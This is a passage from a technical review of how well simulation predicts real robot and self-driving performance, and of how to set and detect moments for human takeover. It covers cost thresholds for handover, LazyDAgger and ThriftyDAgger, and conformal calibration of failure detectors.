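Agreement between simulation and reality varies widely, even within one simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real attempts by five policies at nine tabletop tasks. The tests varied in scene appearance, layout, instruction wording and objects. Average rank correlation, which is based only on the order of the policies, was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but had zero correlation with it when the appearance changed. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each policy had only five real attempts per task and type of change. Giving the policies a little extra training in REALM raised that simulator's average correlation to 0.875.

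The correlation between simulated and real results also depends on the task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials, but its results for opening and closing things were less certain. *X2Real* (2026) tested one policy on many tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks. This fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were added, at which the policy seldom succeeded in simulation.

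Policies can succeed less often in simulation than in the real world. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success, which was right for its own policies but is not a safe general rule. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones, even though the correlation over three policies was 0.88. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its simulated success rates were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points. With errors that large, the simulated rate cannot be used to forecast how often people will have to help.

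Simulators are less reliable at ranking policies that are nearly alike. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, compared 13 versions of a walking policy for the Unitree G1, all saved after the training reward had levelled off. The rank correlation between simulated and real reward was below 0.25. They estimated the worst average reward each policy could get if it visited the simulated states in somewhat different proportions. Ranking by this worst case raised the correlation to as much as 0.55, but they could find the best setting only by comparing with the real results. On uneven ground, the simulated and real rankings of five policies matched perfectly under one reward, but their correlation was −0.3 under another that counted only stability.

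A single fault in the simulated physics can distort a whole benchmark, as the sliding did in Habitat. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines tasks in which a robot places an object in a thin-walled container. The physics engine sometimes registered an overlap of about two centimetres when the object and the wall were not touching, and corrected it by throwing the object out at several metres per second. On five such tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included such an ejection. After Zhou and colleagues corrected the numerical threshold that caused the error, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, compared with 89 before. The corrected simulator's ranking of five policies also followed their ranking on a real robot.

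Engineers can also use simulation to supplement real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method in which they run the policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random sample of those scenes on the robot. The simplest estimate of the real success rate is the success rate across all the simulated scenes plus a correction from the repeated scenes, which is their real success rate minus their simulated one. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and that in the 50 repeated scenes it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in reality. The real rate in those 50 scenes is 10 percentage points lower, so the estimate is 80%.

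The precision depends on how often the paired outcomes agree. If they disagree in five scenes, the 95% margin is about 8.5 points, compared with 11 points from the 50 real trials alone. If they disagree in 15 scenes, with the same totals, the margin grows to 15 points, so this simple estimate is less precise than one that uses only the real trials. More refined versions can give an unhelpful simulator less weight. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, reports that the published method was no more precise than real trials alone when the paired outcomes were weakly correlated.

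### Virtual and physical tests of driving systems

Developers commonly train self-driving systems on real driving data, test them in simulation and then move to real vehicles. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four kinds of test on a small model car. Two driving systems, one a single network and the other made of separate modules, had to keep to a lane and avoid obstacles indoors.

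| Test | Vehicle | What the driving system senses |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated images and depth |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated images and depth |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real sensor data with virtual obstacles added |
| Physical | Real | Real sensor data |

The fully simulated tests underestimated how much real runs vary, because the simulated car moved too perfectly. Using the real car made the motion realistic but left the sensing artificial. Of the three partly or wholly virtual tests, only mixed reality, which also used real cameras, reproduced the failures seen in physical tests. Differences in sensing changed the systems' behaviour more than differences in motion did, but this result comes from a model car driving slowly indoors and may not apply to a full-sized car on a wet road.

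*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, distinguishes two ways a simulated test can mislead. A simulator that is easier than reality misses real failures and gives false confidence, while one that produces failures that wouldn't happen in reality wastes engineers' time on false alarms. False confidence is more dangerous when deciding how much supervision is needed, because it leaves too few people watching.

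### How many trials a rare failure takes

Suppose a machine completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not a stronger claim. Showing 99.99% success, the production target raised in the 2020 debates, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At six minutes per trial, as in the Habitat study, that is 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour days. If one trial fails, about 47,000 are needed. The G1's movement controller failed once in 124 trials, so its true failure rate could be nearly 4%.

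The numbers are much larger for vehicles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres, to take a round figure, an automated fleet would have to drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. In their 2026 survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues also put the distance in the hundreds of millions of kilometres, and add that software changes can require new evidence.

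Running 30,000 trials in a simulator is easy, but it shows only that the policy rarely fails there. More trials reduce the statistical error but not the error caused by differences between the simulator and the real world.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, and trials under similar conditions are not. If a robot can cope with the lighting and floor of one room, it will probably succeed there again and again, so the fiftieth success adds little. A standard approximation for the number of independent trials that $n$ trials are worth is

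$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each room and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same room. Take 300 clean trials, 30 in each of ten rooms. With $\rho = 0.2$ they are worth about 44 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 7%. If each room either always works or always fails, they are worth only ten, and the bound is 26%. Clean trials contain no information about $\rho$, so the tester has to assume a value or, better, use more rooms.

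The 405 real runs in the Habitat study all took place in one room, and so did the 225 real attempts in *SO-101 Bench*. That was enough to compare policies, but it is much weaker evidence of how a robot would do in a different building than one might expect from so many trials.

### How well published studies support their claims

A buyer may have to rely on published results instead of new trials. For each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, He and Xu graded one central claim. Their scale runs from E0, a demonstration without a comparison, to E4, a controlled comparison that reports the number of trials or training runs and how much the results varied.

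In 145 papers (78.4%), the comparison isolated what was transferred, so nothing else could explain the difference. Only 15 (8.1%) also reported the spread of the results. For the 43 claims about sim-to-real transfer, 34 comparisons isolated what was transferred and 3 also reported the spread. He and Xu identified no independent replications, in which a group with no author in common repeats the same comparison. These papers are therefore fairly good evidence that particular methods help, but poor evidence of how much a result might change on another robot.

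The percentages do not describe the whole field, because He and Xu selected the papers for a survey that excludes autonomous driving. One person did the main grading. The scale also does not measure realism, so a simulated experiment can earn the top grade even though a real-robot experiment with a lower grade may be more useful to someone about to deploy a machine.

### From test results to an intervention rate

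The final step is to convert the results of real trials into an expected workload. If a machine attempts $k$ tasks an hour, a share $w_c$ of them falls under condition $c$, and a task under that condition needs a person with probability $p_c$, then

$$\text{interventions per hour} = k\sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

The probability $p_c$ should include every trial in which someone had to help, including those in which the machine merely got stuck.

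Suppose a warehouse robot needs help in 4 of 200 real trials with familiar items (2%) and in 24 of 200 with new ones (12%). The average over all the trials is 7%, but if 90% of the warehouse's items are familiar, the expected rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$, or 1.2 interventions an hour at 40 items an hour. Because there were few trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 0.5 to 1.9 interventions an hour.

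For vehicles, testers count interventions per kilometre instead of per task. Twelve interventions in 6,000 km of test driving average one per 500 km, with a 95% range from one per 290 km to one per 970 km. At an average speed of 25 km/h, the vehicle would need a person to step in about once every 20 hours, with a range of 11 to 39 hours.

Those ranges cover only chance variation in the tests, and the rate on the first day can easily fall outside them. The mix of conditions may differ from the one tested. If 30% of the warehouse's items turn out to be new, the robot will need help 2.0 times an hour instead of 1.2. Choosing a policy by its test results can also make it look better than it is, in real tests as well as simulated ones, so a team that has kept the best of ten versions should estimate that version's rate from fresh trials.

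The software may also have changed since the tests. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several self-driving companies, describes how developers shrink their networks to run on the vehicle's computer by storing numbers less precisely, removing parts of the network or training a smaller copy. They then repeat their simulated tests, but an intervention rate measured on the road with the larger network may not apply to the smaller one.

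The pace of work may differ too. In *SO-101 Bench*, the language-model agent's time limit excluded the time it spent computing while the arm stood still. Its median attempt took 197 seconds, compared with 38 for the policy it used for grasping. An hourly rate based on the official time limit would greatly overstate how many tasks, and so interventions, the arm could fit into an hour. Supervisors who are new to a machine may also step in sooner than test staff, and each unnecessary intervention adds to the count.

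It is therefore sensible to plan the first shifts around the upper end of the range and count interventions from the start. At 1.2 interventions an hour, the warehouse robot should need help about ten times in eight hours, and at 1.9, about fifteen times. If it needs help 25 times, chance probably isn't the reason, and the first thing to check is whether the items and conditions match those in the trials.

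## Setting the rule for when a human takes control

A rule for when a person should take control has to weigh the failures they could prevent by stepping in sooner against the time they would use up and the mistakes they might make by stepping in too often. A forecast of how often the machine will need help is not enough to set this rule.

### The basic rule

Divide the machine's work into short stretches, such as one junction or one grasp. Let $D$ be the loss if a stretch ends in failure, $p$ the probability that the agent fails on it and $q$ the probability that the human would. Let $h$ be the cost of a handover, including the human's time. Leaving the agent in control costs $pD$ on average, and handing over costs $qD + h$. A handover is therefore worthwhile when

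$$(p - q)D > h, \quad\text{or}\quad p > q + \frac{h}{D}$$

With a loss of 10,000 units, a handover cost of 5 and a human failure probability of 0.0005, the threshold is $0.0005 + 5/10{,}000 = 0.001$. If the agent's failure probability on the next stretch is 0.002, a handover saves 15 units on average and costs 5. If it is 0.0008, the human would still be safer, but a handover would save only 3 units, so the agent should keep control.

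The threshold for taking control depends heavily on the stakes. If a failure means a dropped parcel worth 50 units, the threshold rises to a failure probability of about 0.1, so a person should let the robot try anything it will probably manage at least nine times out of ten.

The rule uses averages, which may not be enough when a failure could kill someone. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that $p$ is 0.0002 and a 10% chance that it is 0.006. The average is 0.00078, so the rule leaves the agent in control, but a rule that planned for the worse value would give control to a human. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describes both approaches and warns that planning for the worst case can reduce performance nearly all the time to guard against something very unlikely. But this kind of uncertainty shrinks with more data,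 so the extra caution need not be permanent.

### When the human may respond too late

Suppose the human takes control in time with probability $r$, and otherwise the agent simply carries on. A handover then saves only $r(p-q)D$ on average. It still costs $h$, because the request interrupts the human either way, so the threshold becomes

$$p > q + \frac{h}{rD}$$

In the example, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.0015 if the human intervenes in time in half of cases, and to 0.0055 if they do so in one case in ten. It rises further if a late intervention makes things worse, for example when a driver grabs the wheel halfway through a swerve.

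In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) derive the same condition for a human and a machine that can pass control back and forth over many steps. If leaving the machine in control would be worse by $\Delta$ than human control from then on, trying to override the machine is worthwhile when $\Delta \ge h/r$.

A slow supervisor is a reason to hand over earlier or to slow down, not to leave the agent alone in dangerous situations, because the value of $r$ depends on how much warning the person gets. An alert from the machine can also help. In Banik and Hovakimyan's model, the alert ensures that the transfer succeeds, at an extra cost $a$, so the handover is worthwhile when $\Delta > h + a$. With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the saving needed falls from 10 units to 6. Their theorem as printed omits this comparison with doing nothing, so in some cases it recommends a handover that costs more than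 it saves.

A poorly chosen rule can be worse than no switching at all. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated a drone descending to a target height. The "human" was a second controller that corrected errors faster but at greater cost. Over 1,000 runs, the average cost was 40.5 with the optimal rule, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. A rule that handed over control whenever the drone's error exceeded a fixed size had an average cost of 55.3. It switched 0.92 times per run, compared with 1.8 for the optimal rule, so it probably did worse because it switched at the wrong times. The optimal rule was also given the probability that the human would respond at each moment, which no real system would have in advance.

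### When to stop instead

A machine that can reach a minimal risk condition has a third choice. Suppose a car is approaching thick fog, where its failure probability would be 0.02. Stopping costs 40 units in delay and recovery, and another vehicle might hit the stationary car. The loss, handover cost and human failure probability are the same as before, and the other figures are invented.

| Choice | Failure probability | Other cost | Expected cost |
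|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.02 | 0 | 200 |
| Hand over, human in time 95% of the time | 0.0015 | 5 | 20 |
| Hand over, human in time 30% of the time | 0.014 | 5 | 147 |
| Stop at the kerb | 0.001 | 40 | 50 |
| Stop in a motorway lane | 0.02 | 40 | 240 |

Stopping at the kerb is better than a handover unless the human responds in time at least 80% of the time. A minimal risk condition is therefore better when the machine can reach a safe place by itself and a person probably could not respond soon enough. It also gives a remote assistant minutes instead of seconds to look at the problem. But stopping in a motorway lane is the worst choice in the table, and a humanoid halfway onto a chair cannot stop safely.

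*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a theory of when a policy trained by imitation should stop because the world behaves differently from its training environment. Its example is a car that learned to drive on dry, sunny roads and pulls over in a blizzard. The method finds several policies that all fit the expert's demonstrations, runs one of them, and stops as soon as another would act differently. Goel and colleagues prove that the policy will rarely stop in its training environment, and that in the new one it will do nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The method needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. The theory doesn't account for what happens after the stop, so engineers have to establish separately that the machine can stop safely wherever it might need to.

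### Supervisor burden and separate thresholds

Every switch takes time, because the supervisor has to leave other work and find out what the machine is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the supervisor's burden as

$$B = L\,C + N$$

where $C$ is the number of switches in either direction, $L$ the time each one takes and $N$ the number of actions the human performs. Time is in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of $20L + 20$, and two takeovers of ten actions give $4L + 20$. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the burdens are 220 and 60, although the human does the same amount of work at the controls.

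A single threshold can cause many short takeovers. If the threshold is 0.001 and the agent's estimated failure probability alternates between 0.0009 and 0.0011, control switches between the agent and the human at every stretch.

The loss from switching is itself a reason to have two thresholds. Suppose that, of the 5 units lost in a handover, 3 are for the human's time on each stretch and 2 are for the switch, and that returning control loses 1 unit. Once the human has control, the total for keeping it another stretch is 3 units for time plus 5 of expected loss. The total for returning it is $10{,}000p + 1$, so the human should return control only when $p$ falls below 0.0007. Between 0.0007 and 0.001, whoever has control keeps it. A thermostat avoids rapid switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

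In LazyDAgger, the robot requests help when it predicts that its action would differ from the human's by more than a set threshold. It takes back control only when the difference falls below a lower threshold. While the human is acting, the robot can measure this difference directly instead of predicting it.

Hoque and colleagues compared this with SafeDAgger, an earlier method that uses one threshold for both decisions. A real two-armed robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth, with ten trials per method:

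| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 2 | 8 |
| Switches, all trials | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions, all trials | 34 | 43 |

LazyDAgger needed more human actions, but its total burden on the supervisor is lower whenever switching control takes more than 0.28 times as long as one action. In both of its failed trials, the robot did not ask for help when it should have. A separate threshold for returning control cannot prevent this, because it applies only after the supervisor has taken over. The method also assumes that the task can pause during the switch, as it can with a cloth on a table, whereas a moving vehicle would first have to stop.

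A recent error may be another reason for a human to keep control for longer. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* models errors as occurring in clusters because each one temporarily raises the chance of another. However, the data behind the model come from coding agents and other AI agents that carry out tasks on computers, not from robots.

### Learning when to switch

The examples so far treat the failure probabilities as known. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, developed an algorithm that learns when to switch from experience. They describe the problem as a Markov decision process with two layers. In the upper layer, a switching policy looks at the current state and at who had control last, and chooses the human or the machine. In the lower layer, the chosen controller acts and the environment moves to its next state.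 The total cost over an episode is

$$\sum_t \big[c_{\text{env}}(s_t,a_t) + c_{\text{control}}(d_t) + c_{\text{switch}}(d_t,d_{t-1})\big]$$

where $d_t$ is whoever has control at step $t$. The environment cost covers events such as collisions. The control cost is a charge for each step under the human or the machine, and the switching cost applies only when control changes hands. A higher charge for human control leads to less of it, and a higher switching cost leads to fewer, longer takeovers.

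The algorithm starts with no data on how the human or the machine behaves, or how the environment responds. It estimates these by counting how often each controller chooses each action in each state, and which state follows, and it puts a margin of error around each estimate. Before every episode, it plans backwards from the last step, using the most favourable values within those margins. This makes it try options that might be good, and the results correct any estimates that were too favourable.

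Regret measures how much worse an algorithm does in total than the best possible switching policy. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, apart from logarithmic factors. After 100 times as many steps, the limit on total regret is about ten times higher, so the limit on average regret per step is about a tenth as high. For a single human–machine team, this guarantee is no better than that of UCRL2, a general-purpose learning algorithm. Their algorithm has an advantage when several teams work in similar environments, because the teams can pool what they learn about the environment.

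The researchers tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane road with patches of grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on episodes that began with no other cars, so it drove nearly perfectly on empty roads but badly in traffic. The simulated human judged each lane with some random error but was more reliable than the machine in traffic. The algorithm learned to leave the machine in control on empty roads and switch to the human as traffic increased. It did about as well as UCRL2 with one team and clearly better with ten.

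To learn this, the algorithm had to let the machine drive badly in traffic, which would be unacceptable on a real road. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) address that problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states, so it does not have to find out by trial and error. They prove that the average shortfall from the mentor's performance and the rate of questions both fall towards zero over time, even when some mistakes cannot be undone. These results require that the agent can judge how similar two states are, and that what works in one state works nearly as well in similar ones.

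But progress may be extremely slow. If $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a state, the bound on total regret over $T$ steps grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret per step takes about four million times as many steps.

### Training a machine that will share control

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues take the machine's policy as fixed. Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, train it together with the switching policy, which they call a triage policy. A machine that will not act everywhere doesn't have to be good everywhere, so a limited network can specialise in the situations it will actually handle. Training has two stages:

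1. **Offline.** The machine and triage policies learn from recordings of the human working alone. The method reweights the recorded actions to estimate what would have happened if the machine had sometimes been in control. Nobody is at risk, because the machine does not act.
2. **On-policy.** The human and the machine share control, and both policies keep learning from the results. This stage can reveal effects that the recordings don't contain, such as a person performing worse just after a switch.

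In one simulated driving test, the human did not notice cars, and no machine policy of the permitted type could recognise grass. Together they did better than either alone. In another test, the machine could not recognise stones, and the human overlooked cars for one step after each switch. A system with a fixed machine policy handed control to the human because of a stone, and the human then drove into the path of a car. The jointly trained system had learned to keep the machine in control in that situation.

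These results show how the method works, but it is a long way from practical use. The second stage took 100,000 to 200,000 episodes of shared control, far more than any real driver could provide.

Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used simulator data to train a policy for when a robot should request help. They then tested it with twenty people, mostly novices, who each supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions. While the robot explored, the participants also checked the objects it had detected.

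| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The fixed thresholds triggered an alert when the robot had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The learned policy mostly sent alerts when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help. This is close to comparing $p$ with $q$, as in the basic rule, and it probably explains why fewer alerts produced more useful help. The participants did not trust the robot significantly more, and the study covered only one kind of task.

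A second learned agent can step in instead of a person. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that decides when to intervene during real-world training, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human as a safety backup.

### Matching supervision to the cause

Knowing why a machine falls short can help people decide how to supervise it. The mapping below is an inference from the performance losses above and from how each kind of failure tends to appear. None of these studies tested it.

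Failures from too little capacity tend to recur in the same situations, so engineers can often identify them before deployment and exclude those situations from the operational design domain. If a delivery robot exceeds the takeover threshold on almost every cobbled street, keeping it off those streets takes less human effort than calling on someone at each one.

Where training data is thin, the machine has trouble in situations that are rare and hard to list in advance, which suggests letting it call for human help when it needs it. This approach relies on the machine to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar, which is its weak point. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, in 19 simulated environments that differed from training. No method was best in every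 environment, and their results fell well short of the best possible. The paper also suggests a way for engineers to choose between takeover rules before deployment, when no real expert is available yet. A weaker policy, trained on only a few tasks, stands in for the machine, and the fully trained policy stands in for the expert.

A simulator mismatch can affect ordinary operation from the first day, and nobody knows in advance by how much, so a robot or vehicle needs close supervision when it is first deployed and again after its hardware or site changes. This supervision could last a long time, because showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.001 per stretch of operation takes about 3,000 independent stretches without a failure. New motors make some of the earlier evidence irrelevant.

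The driving simulations provide counterexamples to this mapping. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues used a machine with thin data, since it had trained on roads without traffic. But traffic is easy to see, so an operator could exclude busy roads instead of providing help on demand. The machine that could not recognise grass had a limitation that no further training would remove, so the mapping says it should be kept away from grass. But grass appeared all along the road, so excluding it would have left the machine almost nowhere to drive, and sharing control worked well. Simulator mismatch has exceptions too, since failures caused by a draining battery or worn parts may appear only after the close supervision has ended.

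The cause is therefore only a first guide, and how early someone can recognise the trouble matters more. If operators can identify a condition before a trip, they can keep the machine out of it. If the machine can detect the problem while a person still has time to respond, it can ask for help. If the trouble shows only as it happens, someone has to be watching closely already, or the machine needs a safe way to stop. At a blind junction, for example, the car cannot get the information it needs in time, but the operator knows where the junction is and can route the car around it or have an assistant with a roadside camera ready.

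## Detecting in operation that the machine needs help

A machine can call for help only if something it can measure changes when trouble begins, or preferably earlier. Researchers use five main kinds of signal. None of the studies below sorted failures by cause, so the links drawn here between signals and causes are inferred from how each signal works.

### Five signals and what each can detect

**Disagreement among copies of the policy.** Engineers train several copies, each on a different random sample of the training data, and compare their outputs. If five copies output gripper movements of 20, 21, 19, 20 and 20 mm, the variance is 0.4 mm². If the outputs are 5, 30, −10, 22 and 13 mm, the variance is about 192 mm², which suggests that the training data contained little about this situation.

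Disagreement among copies of a policy is a good sign of too little training data, but it misses errors in the simulator. If every copy trained with a friction coefficient of 0.8, every copy will squeeze a wet bottle too lightly, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the policy is reliable. Copies can also agree when they lack information, as when they all steer straight at a van because the camera can't show which side is open. If the network is too small, its copies may all make the same poor compromise.

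Many current policies generate their actions partly at random, so a detector can draw several plans from one policy, with no need to train copies of it. The plans may differ widely even when nothing is wrong, since there may be two good ways round an obstacle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the plans' entropy, which is low when they cluster around a few definite options and high when they scatter. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compares plans made at successive moments, since a robot that plans to go left, then right, then left again is probably in trouble.

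**Distance from the training data.** A policy's network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called features. The detector measures how far these features are from those of the training images, usually in units of their normal spread. A large distance can reveal unfamiliar objects, rooms or lighting, or differences between simulated and real images. If all the training images were simulated, the detector may flag every real image as unfamiliar, and it will need data from real runs as a baseline.

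Detectors based on distance miss failures in scenes that look ordinary, such as those caused by wrong friction or a network that is too small. They also flag harmless novelty. Agia and colleagues changed the dimensions of a box that two simulated robots had to close. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time, but three distance-based detectors flagged every success. A detector that compared successive plans caught 99% of the failures and flagged only 7% of the successes.

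**A learned estimate of the chance of success** comes from a separate network trained on past runs to predict whether the present one will succeed. It can detect any cause that produced failures in those runs, including limited capacity. But if the network was trained only in simulation, it also learned the simulator's errors. If a light squeeze always held the bottle in simulation, the estimate stays high until the real bottle falls. Training on real failures can correct this.

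A detector can compare the sensor readings that a model predicts after each action with the actual readings. This is the most direct test for a simulator with the wrong physics. If the simulator predicts that an arm will move 9 mm and it moves 6 mm, the load, the friction or the motor is not as modelled. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses this prediction error as an alarm score. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) warn in *VLA-FAIL* that such monitors need an extra trained model, and that they are noisy and need a lot of computation when they predict images. Joint positions are therefore probably an easier place to start.

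Predictions from the training simulator will show a constant error on the first day. Predictions from a model learned from the real machine's normal runs already account for that error, so they reveal only changes such as wear or a new load. Neither kind reveals a bad decision if its results are predictable, because a car that steers into a van moves exactly as predicted.

**Lack of progress.** A timer or a second model can check whether the task is advancing. Because this check is based on results, it can reveal failures from any cause, but it comes too late to prevent a fall or a collision. Agia and colleagues gave a recording of the run so far, the task description and the time limit to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about video. One such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to reply.

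In their tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, comparing successive plans caught 44% of failures. Adding the slower video check raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The policies had learned from human demonstrations and failed because conditions had changed, but a policy trained with the wrong physics could fail in the same way.

### ThriftyDAgger: novelty, risk and a budget of attention

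*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines disagreement among copies of the robot's control policy with an estimate of its chance of success. Many later detectors use versions of these two signals. The robot first learns from human demonstrations, then practises and asks a person to take over when it needs help. The person's actions become new training data.

For the novelty test, each copy of the policy outputs an action. The algorithm calculates the variance of each component of the action, such as movement to the left or right, across the copies and then averages these variances.

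For the risk test, another network estimates the discounted probability of reaching the goal:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,\mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}}(s_k)\right], \qquad \text{Risk} = 1 - \hat{Q}$$

$\mathbb{1}_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise, and $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate. In training, the target is 1 once the task is complete, and before that it is $\gamma$ times the estimate for the next step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that is certain to finish in 20 steps has a $Q$ of 0.82 and a risk of 0.18. Risk therefore rises with distance from the goal as well as with danger, so it would be a mistake to use it directly as a failure probability in a cost rule.

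The risk test is meant to detect difficult moments that the robot has met many times, such as when a ring is wedged against the side of the cylinder it should slide over. LazyDAgger uses the predicted difference between the robot's action and a person's, which is a poorer guide to such moments. Hoque and colleagues point out that a large difference may not matter while a gripper crosses open space, but can matter a great deal during a grasp.

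The robot asks for help if either its novelty score or its risk score exceeds its threshold. An unfamiliar state triggers a request even when the risk score is low, because the risk network is a learned predictor and may underestimate risk in states far from its training data. With a person available to help, robots using the full method succeeded in all 20 simulated tests, compared with 12 without the novelty test and 18 without the risk test. Each version had trained its own policy, so the differences reflect training as well as requests for help.

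The algorithm sets both thresholds from a budget $\alpha$, the share of time steps at which the supervisor is willing to receive a request. For novelty, it collects the scores of all the states the robot has visited and picks the threshold that a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. It does the same for risk. With a budget of 1% and 10,000 recorded states, 100 states exceed each threshold. Because either test can trigger a request, the total can approach 2%. In simulation, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

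A budget controls how often the robot requests help but does not ensure that it operates safely. If 5% of states become dangerous in winter and engineers recalculate the thresholds from recent data, the robot will still request help at only 1 or 2% of steps.

In the user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots threading rings over cylinders. Between requests for help, they played a card-matching game, which stood in for other work. The study compared ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and constant watching. Under constant watching, participants had no card game and decided for themselves when to step in. The figures are averages per session.

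| | Constant watching | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Average idle time of robots, in steps | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58% more pairs. They also did better than people who watched all the time, probably because watching three robots at once is hard. However, the robots could wait safely for help, and they worked in the same simulator they had trained in, so the study didn't test whether the alarms still work when there is a reality gap. In a separate experiment, a real surgical robot learned to route a cable around four pegs. It succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts alone and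 in all 15 with help.

### Conformal thresholds

Most newer detectors set the threshold from a limit on false alarms instead of a budget. The usual method is conformal calibration, which in its simplest form has four steps:

1. Choose $\alpha$, the largest acceptable share of successful runs that trigger an alarm.
2. Record $n$ successful runs that the detector has not trained on, and note the highest score in each.
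3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the threshold.
4. In operation, raise an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold.

With $\alpha$ at 5% and 19 successful runs, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold. This holds whatever the scores measure. With fewer runs, the method can't guarantee a false-alarm rate that low. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each real task, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

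Scores often rise and fall during a normal task, so many detectors use a threshold that varies with time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* does this but omits the small-sample correction, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could equally well have come in any order. That is no longer true when the machine moves to a new site or its parts wear.

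In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) calibrated failure detectors on a real two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills, then gave it a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, or a towel of an unfamiliar colour. Most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Those runs were often slow or jerky, which made their scores higher than normal. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone had to collect those runs first.

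A simulator can cause the opposite problem. If engineers calibrate on simulated runs and the policy is confidently wrong on the real machine, its score may never reach the threshold.

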